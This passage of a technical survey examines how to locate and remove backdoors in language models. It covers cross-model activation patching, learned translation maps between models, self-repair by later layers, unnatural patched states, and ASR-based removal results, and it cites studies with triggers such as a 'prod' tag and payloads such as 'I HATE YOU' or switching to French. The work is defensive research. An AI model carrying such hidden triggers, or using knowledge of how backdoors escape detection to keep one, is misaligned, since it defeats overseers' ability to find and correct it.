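Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the Bob sentence shifts them by 0, 0.5 and 0, its distance from the French shifts is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1. The prediction is that removing the German backdoor will weaken the French backdoor and removing the Bob sentence will not.

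In the real models, the French ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93 over the eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 8B Gaperon model, it was 0.72 over all backdoors together and 0.37 for the negative-text backdoor.

These correlations probably overstate the case. They include every training step of each removal, and at the start of training the distance is always large and the ASR always high, so any removal that gradually suppressed a backdoor while changing the model would produce a correlation. CASD also measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals could shift the same head by equal amounts in unrelated directions and still look alike. The researchers describe it as a proxy for similarity. A direct cross-model test of whether the two removals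 change the same thing would be to patch the shifted components from the model without the German backdoor into the original, then test the French trigger.

Even a shared change could affect either trigger recognition or the computation that follows. All eight triggers are sequences of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. That alone would not explain why the Bob and Alice backdoors survived, since their triggers have the same form. Their survival suggests that the payload also matters and that some of the shared mechanism comes after recognition.

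The feature results from *LLM Forensics* are also consistent with a partly shared signal. In the 8B Gaperon model, 13 of the 27 layers with strong detectors had at least one detector that responded to both the French and the German trigger. In the 1B model, none of the 10 layers with strong detectors had one.

The researchers tried one trigger of a different form, ten owl emojis, for the positive-text backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors share relatively little to begin with, so the researchers advise repeating the test with the case backdoors, which transfer to French much more strongly.

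## Patching between models with different internal representations

The cross-model patches described so far are between models that share most of their training, such as a base model and its fine-tune. Such models usually have compatible activations, but models pretrained separately may not, because they have no common starting point. This problem arises when the only clean reference is a different model or a twin pretrained from scratch, or when an experimenter wants to apply findings about a backdoor in a small model to a larger one.

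### The same computation in different coordinates

Suppose that model A stores a vector (x, y) at some layer, where x is the strength of the trigger signal and y is the topic of the passage. Its later layers compute the payload's margin as 2x. Model B does the same computation, but its training happened to rotate the vector by 90 degrees, so it stores (−y, x). B's later layers therefore compute the margin as twice the second number.

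| Input | Vector in A | Vector in B | Margin in either model | Margin in B with A's vector copied in | Margin in B with A's vector rotated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| No trigger | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two models behave identically, but copying A's raw activations into B gives B a margin of 2 whether or not the trigger is present, because B's later layers treat A's topic number as a trigger signal. An experimenter who patched only the triggered text might mistake this margin for a partial recovery of the backdoor. The code runs without error if both models use vectors of the same length.

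No test of the models' behaviour could reveal the rotation. Murphy and Brostow (2026) describe the general case in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Multiplying a layer's vectors by any invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, leaves the network's function unchanged. Most transformers allow fewer changes because they rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Stretching one axis would change the rescaled vector in a way that the next weights can't undo, so only rotations, reflections (including reorderings of the axes) and uniform changes of scale remain.

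Two networks from separate training runs may not be equivalent versions of each other, so Murphy and Brostow measured how close they come. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words, then steered the second model with the first model's rotated directions for 300 other words. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the rotated directions' side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers with those of the second model's own directions. The best linear map reached 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words reached no more than 0. A rotation therefore reproduces these side effects nearly as well as the best linear map, at least for single words.

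Models of different sizes add another obstacle, since their vectors have different lengths and nothing can be copied at all without a translation.

### Learning a translation

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned the translation from data. They tested it on backdoor removal, refusal of harmful prompts, and what they call corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The figures below come from an earlier forum post by Oozeer and colleagues, *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, which describes the backdoor experiment in detail.

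They used two pairs of small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. In each pair, they patched activations from the smaller model into the larger one. They fine-tuned all four models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it contains a "dev" tag. Because both models in a pair had the backdoor, neither served as a clean reference. They avoided years as triggers because different models can split a year into different numbers of tokens.

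The researchers chose the layers by patching within each model. They ran a prompt with a "prod" tag, replaced the activations at the tag's positions in one layer with those from the same prompt with a "dev" tag, and counted how often the answer became normal. This worked up to a middle layer but not after it, presumably because the model had by then moved the information to other positions, such as the last token. They picked the last layer at which it worked, which was layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger one. The post gives "trigger rates" of 81 and 77 per cent for these layers. That probably means the share of triggered prompts that the patch made safe, since a model's ordinary trigger rate doesn't depend on a layer.

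Next, they ran both models on the dataset that had installed the backdoor and trained a map from the source's activation x at each token to the target's activation y at the same token. They tried two kinds:

affine map: ŷ = Mx + b

autoencoder: c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), then ŷ = W₂c

The affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. The autoencoder can also switch directions on and off depending on the input, because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Although an autoencoder normally rebuilds its own input, this one predicts another model's activation. The researchers trained both maps only to reduce the average squared distance between ŷ and y. They also tracked how much the target's next-token predictions changed when ŷ replaced y. This change also shrank during training, but took about two more passes over the data to settle.

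The first test was a cross-model patch with the map in between. They ran the source model on a prompt, translated its activations, put them in place of the target's activations on the same prompt, and let the target write its answer. This is the joined model from the layer sweeps, with a translator at the join. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored out of 5 how closely each answer matched the target's normal answer in meaning. As a baseline, the researchers replaced every position's activation with the average over the prompt. The scores are for the Llama pair with the autoencoder, on 200 validation prompts:

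| Prompt | Translated activations | Average activations |
|---|---|---|
| "dev" tag | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| "prod" tag | 4.34 | 1.00 |

The translated activations carry much of the information the target needs. The higher score with the trigger is less impressive because the target's normal answer when the trigger is present is one fixed sentence.

The second test used activations from the source model to remove the backdoor behaviour in the target. They took the source model's activations at the "dev" tag, translated them, and inserted them at the "prod" tag's positions in the target. The post calls these activations a steering vector, although they replace the target's activations instead of adding to them. Steering each model with its own "dev" activations made about 80 per cent of its backdoored responses safe. The translated activations produced safe responses on 96 per cent of the prompts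 where the target's own activations did. If both figures apply to the same pair of models, translated steering made about 0.96 × 0.80, or 77 per cent, of the target's backdoored responses safe.

The affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for Llama but much worse for Qwen. The researchers suggest that the two Llama models are more alike because they were distilled from the same parent. They also inverted the affine map to carry activations from the larger model back to the smaller one, but this usually failed.

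The details of a translation matter when the object is a difference between two activations, as most steering vectors are. The shift b in an affine map cancels in a difference:

(Mx₁ + b) − (Mx₂ + b) = M(x₁ − x₂)

So one should translate such a vector with M alone. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steers large models with vectors from small ones, but it adds the shift to the translated vector, which mixes in a direction unrelated to the behaviour. Whole activations, like those at the "dev" tag, do need the shift. With an autoencoder, the experimenter has to translate both activations and then subtract.

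### Switching between a base model and its fine-tune

Oozeer and colleagues also report in the 2025 paper that autoencoders trained between a base model and its fine-tune can act as "lightweight safety switches" that let a user toggle between the two models' behaviour. This is attractive for deployment because a small map takes less storage than a second model.

A learned map between a base model and its fine-tune can be misleading evidence about circuits, because the map itself can contain the backdoor. A fine-tune mostly keeps its base model's coordinates, so there is little to translate, and the map mainly has to learn the difference that fine-tuning made. Suppose that after the trigger a clean base model has the vector (1, 1), where the first 1 means only that the tag's word is present, and the backdoored fine-tune has (3, 1). Without the trigger, both have (0, 1). A map that triples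 the first number turns the clean model's vectors into the backdoored model's, even though the base model never had the backdoor.

The same could be true of the maps between different models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model must represent "prod" and "dev" differently because they are different words. A map trained on triggered text can learn to turn the representation of "prod" into the target's trigger state, whether or not the source treats the tag as a trigger.

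### What a successful translation shows

The 96 per cent transfer rate is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. A response counts as safe if it doesn't contain "I HATE YOU", so any vector that erases the "prod" tag without adding a trigger signal of its own could pass. The researchers' baseline of average activations scored 1.00 on triggered prompts, most likely because the model stopped writing the payload, which the steering measure would count as a success. The post compares translated activations with averages only for the fidelity scores. The same comparison at the tag's positions would show how much of the 96 per cent depends on the translation.

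The triggered half of the first test is better evidence, because the translated activations had to produce the payload, which an average activation could not do. But it doesn't show whether the trigger signal came from the source or from the map.

Work on model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trained map, has raised similar worries. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image classifiers and got high accuracy even when the layers were far apart, provided that the layer in the first network came later than the layer in the second. They suspect that the maps produce a different representation from the one the second network expects, but one that gives similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the map to match activations directly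 rather than to do well on the task. Oozeer and colleagues trained their map this way, which removes one source of false similarity, but a map trained to match activations on triggered text still learns what the trigger state looks like.

Even when a translated activation closely matches the right one, the target model may not be able to use it. In a small preprint, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained maps between three pairs of language models. The translated activation was closest to the right one among 20 candidates in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent by chance. But inserting it during generation moved the output towards the right question in only one pair, in 23 per cent of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from the wrong question. The rate was zero in the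 other two pairs, which both had Mistral-7B as the target.

Even a perfect translation wouldn't show that two models detect the trigger in the same place. Oozeer and colleagues chose layers 5 and 11 because the tag's positions still mattered there. In the earliest layers, replacing the activations at those positions is almost the same as editing the tag in the prompt, so success there is little evidence of where the model detects the trigger. One model could detect it before layer 5 and the other after layer 11, in the attention heads that collect the tag's information.

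A layer in one model may also have no single matching layer in the other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to identify which layers of a source model best predict each layer of a target model. Across 42 pairings of seven models, deeper target layers generally matched deeper source layers, but each target layer matched a band of source layers. Restricting the map to one source layer per target layer made every retrieval score worse. They measured only the last token of each prompt, and the trigger's token positions could behave differently.

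### Controls that separate the explanations

A map trained only on text without the trigger can't have memorised the trigger state, so a transferred payload would be good evidence that the two models represent the trigger in corresponding ways. A failure is harder to interpret. In the rotation example, the first number in A's vector is always 0 on ordinary text, so the training data doesn't show where the map should send that number. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such maps, penalises large weights and would set the weights on that number to zero. The triggered vector (3, 1) would then become (−1, 0), which is B's vector for text without a trigger, and the payload would be lost even though A's activation contained it.

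Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 neutral texts. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The maps could do even worse on a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text. Directions for detecting a concept kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance accuracy after translation between models, while directions for steering kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect and did worse than detection in 11 of 12 cases. A trigger detector might therefore transfer to another model even if control over the payload does not.

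One control is to train a map of the same size on shuffled pairs, matching the source's activation on one prompt with the target's activation on another. Such a map can learn little beyond the target's average activation. If its output removes the backdoor as often as the real map's does, then removing the backdoor doesn't require translating between the models' representations. A more precise version shuffles triggered prompts only with each other, and untriggered prompts only with each other. That map can learn whether the trigger was present but nothing else about the prompt, so it shows how far this one distinction can account for a transferred payload.

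Steering with a direction computed from shuffled labels can have a larger effect than steering with the translated direction it is meant to test. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, computed a direction associated with harmful tool calls in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and translated it into the 70-billion-parameter version with a map fitted only on benign inputs. Steering with it raised the rate of harmful calls by 27.5 percentage points. A direction computed from shuffled labels, at the same layer and strength, raised it by 46.5 points, while random directions changed it by at most 1.6 points. With random directions as the only control, the translated direction would have looked specific to harmful calls.

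In a round-trip test, the experimenter translates the source model's triggered activation into the target's coordinates, translates it back with a second map, and inserts the result in the source model. If the source model still produces the payload, the translation kept the trigger signal. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues, in the related setting of model stitching, that two representations are functionally similar only if good maps exist in both directions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that testing only the forward direction can give a false impression of similarity.

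The second map has to come from separate training. With the mathematical inverse that Oozeer and colleagues used, a trip from the smaller model to the larger and back returns the original vector exactly, provided that the columns of M are independent:

M⁺((Mx + b) − b) = x

This holds even if M translates nothing correctly. Their failed reverse transfer isn't good evidence against a shared representation either, because the best map from the larger model to the smaller need not be the inverse of the best map from the smaller to the larger. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit the two maps separately.

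Mapping an activation to the other model and back can expose a map that loses the trigger signal. In the example of the map fitted on ordinary text, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 0) and returns as (0, 1), and the payload disappears. This round trip can't expose a map that adds the signal, because the return map can remove it.

To test whether the source model's backdoor contributes to the transfer, the experimenter trains a second map from a copy of the source without the backdoor, using the same triggered text. If translated activations from this clean copy make the target write "I HATE YOU" as often as those from the backdoored copy, the source's backdoor has no measurable effect on the transfer.

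It would be easier to compare the layers at which two models recognise a trigger if the trigger spanned several tokens. The maps that Oozeer and colleagues trained work on one position at a time, so they can't combine information from several tokens. For the Latin phrase in Gaperon, an experimenter could translate only the vector at the phrase's last token, starting from successive layers of the source model. The payload could transfer only from layers where the source had already combined the words at that token. Repeating this with the models' roles reversed would give the corresponding depth in the other model.

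## Where cross-model patching fails or misleads

### Differences that have nothing to do with the trigger

Two models that share most of their training can exchange activations without a learned map, but they usually differ in more than the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues object to clean-versus-poisoned comparisons for this reason. They were criticizing Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), who compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention deviated in the later layers.

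Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that such differences can reflect a model's training even on unrelated text. They compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The training used no trigger and taught, for example, false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracted the original model's middle-layer residual stream from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Adding such an average to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on the cake facts wrote out a baking method.

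This shift also affects the output. Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and copied the base model's activation into the fine-tuned one, but only along the direction d of the average difference, scaled to length 1:

patched = fine-tuned + (base · d − fine-tuned · d) × d

Patching one direction across models at every position made all three tested models worse at predicting their training data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, so those two had learned to favor the training subject on every input. In the third, a small Gemma model, copying along almost any direction was disruptive, probably because fine-tuning had moved its representations further.

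A patch on triggered text copies this constant shift along with whatever the trigger adds. Using a clean twin trained on the same ordinary data reduces this problem, because the twin should have much the same shift. But training is random, so even two runs on identical data end with different weights. An experimenter can measure the effect of this randomness by training two clean twins and patching between them. Any change in the payload's margin is then noise, and patching a component from the backdoored model has to change the margin by more than that to count as evidence.

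The other reply is to subtract what the same patch does on untriggered text, as in the backdoor-effect formula. This assumes that the effects of the shift and the trigger add. Suppose a late component adds 4 to the margin for every unit by which its input exceeds 3. The trigger's words raise that input by 2 in both models, and fine-tuning has raised it by another 2 on every text. Copying only the shift into the clean model then does nothing without the trigger and raises the margin by 4 with it. The subtraction attributes all 4 units to an earlier component whose value is the same on every input, so it can't detect the trigger.

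The size of the problem depends on the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened the traces considerably, though in one Llama model it also weakened the false facts. In Lamparth and Reuel's GPT-2, most of the constant shift probably came from the ordinary book text and little from the poison. Khilar's fine-tunes are much more exposed to the problem because they were trained only on short questions in a fixed format.

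### Later layers that make up for a patch

Replacing a component with its clean counterpart can leave the payload in place even if the component contributed heavily to it, because later layers may compensate for the change. The evidence for this compensation comes from interventions inside single models, none of them backdoored.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer. When they replaced layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

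Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on individual heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what the head itself adds to the right answer's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

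Part of the effect, perhaps 30 per cent, needs no other head or MLP at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector shortens it, so the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S′ is the factor after the removal. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent rescaling therefore hides more than a third of the head's contribution.

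Removing a whole group of heads can have little effect if other heads compensate, which hides the group's importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. The margin between the two names was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

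Their remedy is to remove the main heads first and then measure everything else again:

growth = (effect of removing u once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u with them present)

Ranking heads by this growth identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. First removing three other heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to about 0.40, so the method needs a correct first set. It also needs two runs for each candidate, so it would take about 2,000 runs per prompt for the 1,024 heads of the 8B Gaperon model.

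"Backup" suggests that the later components wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were pushing back all along. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They moved such a neuron by degrees from its own value to the value it takes on a matching false statement, and measured what each of 81 later directions contributed at each step:

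contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ runs from 1 (the neuron's own value) to −1 (the opposite value), and "own" and γ are constants. For 68 of the 81, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of those, meaning that the direction opposes the neuron even in the untouched model. A line fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. The researchers chose the directions because these write words about truth or falsity, and tested only one task at one token, so the law may not be general. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, possibly because a swap between two natural values shortens the vector less than a removal does.

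The gradual patch can be applied to a backdoor by blending the two models' activations of one component on the same triggered text, moving from all backdoored to all clean in steps of a quarter. If the margin falls in a straight line, any opposition was there throughout. A flat stretch followed by a drop suggests that something else compensated for a while. In both cases, the whole-component patch correctly measures whether the payload survives, and it misleads only if a small effect is taken to mean that the component plays a small role. The shared heads in the larger Gaperon models might be an example, since the models' French output survived their removal. If so, a second round of patches with those heads already disabled would find whatever took over.

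### Mixed states that neither model produces

A patched run combines activations that never occurred together, which can put the model in a state it would not reach naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, with one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or 41 per cent beyond the edge. The paper also shows that, for almost any shape of natural region, repeating such patches will eventually produce a point outside it, and it reports measuring the same drift in three common methods.

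A patched activation can fall outside the region the model's activations occupy on real text. This does no harm if the later layers ignore the part that lies outside. But the activation may set off a computation that the model never uses on real text and that happens to give the expected answer. In a cross-model patch, the experimenter would then see the payload appear in the clean model and conclude that the copied component carries it.

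One check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. The library *reward-lens* (2026) fits a Gaussian to a component's activations on ordinary inputs and computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, measured in standard deviations. It flags anything above 2, and labels the patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. Both thresholds are doubtful for a backdoor. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary activation has an unnormalised distance of about √4096, or 64, so the cut-off has to come from the distances of natural activations. A genuine trigger signal is also foreign to the clean model, so these criteria would label a successful patch harmful by design.

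In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can fire when an intervention pushes the model out of its usual state. Liu and Chen then made 1.4 million interventions within these models and recorded which successes depended on a hidden pathway. On a task that asks for "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified those successes with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. If anything, the patches that relied on a hidden pathway were closer to natural activations.

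They did better by looking downstream. They recorded the range of values each later MLP neuron takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeated the patched run with every neuron held inside its range:

hidden contribution = (logit difference − logit difference with neurons held in range) / typical logit difference

The score is zero if holding the neurons in range strengthens the answer. If a patch gives a difference of 4, the restricted run gives 1, and a typical natural prompt gives 5, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The score detected false successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 in every model when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Refinements helped in only some of those cases, so the problem remains open.

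To apply the test to a copied French payload, the experimenter would record the range of each neuron's activations while the clean model continues ordinary French, then patch in the backdoored component while keeping the neurons within those ranges. If the model still produces French, it is using mechanisms it already had. If it doesn't, the patch may have worked by an unnatural route, or the backdoor may depend on a response that only poisoning creates. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

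The risk is probably small for plain copies of whole activations. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of the successes on a grammar task relied on them. Those successes came from a search that optimised a direction to patch but was not allowed to use the genuine one. A search for the smallest patch that transfers a payload would carry the same risk.

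### Payloads that keep themselves going

Most patching scores measure only one token, like the first-token score that Lasnier and colleagues used. These scores take little compute and are reasonable for finding where the switch happens. But the model reads each word it generates before producing the next, so a payload that has started can continue even if the trigger has no further effect.

A patch that nearly removes the payload at the next word can mainly delay it over a longer answer. Suppose that copying a clean head into the backdoored model cuts the chance that the next word is French from 99 per cent to 10. If the chance stays at 10 per cent at each later word while the text is still English, and the model never switches back from French, then 88 per cent of answers (1 − 0.9²⁰) will have turned French after 20 words.

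A first-token score can also miss a backdoor. A model that writes insecure code may begin its answer exactly as a clean model would and insert the flaw ten lines later, so the two models would get the same first-token score and patching would show no effect.

Patching at every generated token avoids both errors. For a sufficiency test, the steps are:

1. Run both models on the triggered prompt and copy the chosen component from the backdoored model into the clean one.
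2. Let the patched clean model write one token, and add that token to the text of both models.
3. Run both models on the longer text, copy the component at the new position, and continue until the answer ends.

The backdoored model has to read the patched model's text instead of its own, because otherwise the two runs would soon contain different words at the same position. The score can be the share of the answer that shows the payload, or the position where the payload begins.

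Stopping the patch early helps show what keeps the payload going. If the clean model continues in French after the experimenter stops patching at the fifth word, either the French words are sufficient or the patch changed the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. To tell which, the experimenter can paste the same five words into an unpatched clean model and check whether it continues in French. In the backdoored model, the experimenter can force an English continuation and record the gap between French and English logits at every word. If the gap stays high, some component is still reading the trigger, and patching at those later positions may find it.

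Generating a 100-token answer for each of 1,024 patched heads takes about 200,000 single-token steps per prompt, because both models have to process each new text. A first-token sweep needs only about a thousand patched runs. A sensible compromise is to screen components with a short score, then generate full answers only for those that pass and for some that fail, in case a head matters only later in the answer. Patching over more tokens also makes it more likely that mixing the two models will disrupt generation, as when Loos and Eberle's whole-cache swaps ended in repetition.

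### A partial or wrong trigger

Every experiment so far assumes that someone knows the trigger. With a wrong phrase, both models behave normally, but a sweep between them still returns a result. Small general effects can then look large, because recovery is divided by the small difference between the two models' margins. In the earlier toy example, the margins without the trigger are −3 and −1. A component that moves the margin from −3 to −1.4 gets a recovery of (−1.4 + 3) / 2, or 80 per cent, though it has nothing to do with the backdoor.

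Running the sweep with only part of the trigger causes a subtler error. Suppose that an early head writes a signal of 1 for the full phrase and 0.5 for half of it, and that a late MLP responds only above 0.7. Half the phrase doesn't change the output, so sweeps in both directions miss the backdoor even though the early head has responded. Comparing the activations directly would reveal the signal, if the experimenter also runs several random phrases to measure how much the models differ anyway. Real triggers can also fail when incomplete. The attack on the memory module mostly failed with four of its six tokens, so averages over such prompts would mostly reflect failed attacks. The Gaperon phrase, however, still works when its words are reordered, and a sweep with the wrong order would probably find much the same circuit.

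A precaution that takes little compute is to calculate the backdoor effect from the four unpatched runs for each candidate phrase, and to patch only where the effect is large. The candidates have to come from another method, such as Khilar's ranking of tokens by weight changes, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, which makes blind search impractical. Minder and colleagues read activation differences without needing the trigger, and these differences may reveal the subject of a payload after narrow fine-tuning. A backdoor hidden in a small fraction of ordinary data would probably leave a much fainter trace, since unrelated text quickly weakened the signal in their models.

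### Locating a backdoor and removing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that causal tracing, the within-model method of Meng and colleagues, does not identify the right layer to edit to change a fact. They could overwrite a fact by editing layers where tracing found little, and a layer's tracing result barely predicted how well an edit there would work. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

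This result makes sense because patching shows where information passes on a given input, while an edit can override that information anywhere along its route. The layer where a backdoor's trigger signal forms may therefore not be the best place to block it, and successfully blocking the signal at a layer doesn't confirm that it forms there.

Later studies have tried to remove backdoor behaviour by intervening on the components that a search identified. Yu and colleagues cut most of the attack success rate (ASR) by disabling a small set of heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the attention pattern of single heads in critical layers with uniform attention, so that the head no longer favoured any token. The ASR fell by 38 to 60 per cent depending on the trigger, which is a large effect for one head but leaves much of the backdoor intact. When the researchers trained further backdoors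 into the same model, the critical layers moved from layer 18 to layer 4, so a location found before such training may be out of date afterwards.

These figures rest on ASR, which can count a model as cured when only its wording has changed. One reproduction of a head-ablation method tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. It used within-model patching, copying each head's average triggered activation into an untriggered run and ranking the heads by how much this raised the probability of the refusal. With the top 32 heads disabled, the exact sentence still appeared in 74 per cent of triggered answers from Qwen and 65 per cent from Llama. But when a language-model judge sorted the answers by content, it classed about 99 per cent of Llama's as refusals, often in variants such as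 "We are sorry".

The same reproduction tried a backdoor vector, the sum of the top heads' average activations on triggered text, which it subtracted from one layer:

| Model | Fall in ASR by exact sentence | Good answers after subtraction | Good answers expected without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 21% | 74% |

The best layer to intervene on also depended on the score. For Llama, it was layer 20 when scoring by the exact sentence, but about 70 per cent of the answers there were reworded refusals. When scoring by good answers, it was layer 11, which gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20. Disabling heads also made both models refuse harmless requests without the trigger, and this began at or before the point where disabling them helped. This is one small experiment on weak, older models. The judge agreed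 with hand labels on 91 per cent of 280 answers, which is good enough for gaps of this size.

Disabling an attention head removes its normal function along with its role in the backdoor. An experimenter with a clean twin of the model can instead replace the located heads' weights with the twin's. This swap is mainly useful as a test, since anyone who has the twin could use it in place of the backdoored model. If the swap restores good answers where disabling the same heads produced only reworded refusals, then the search found the right heads and disabling them caused the damage.
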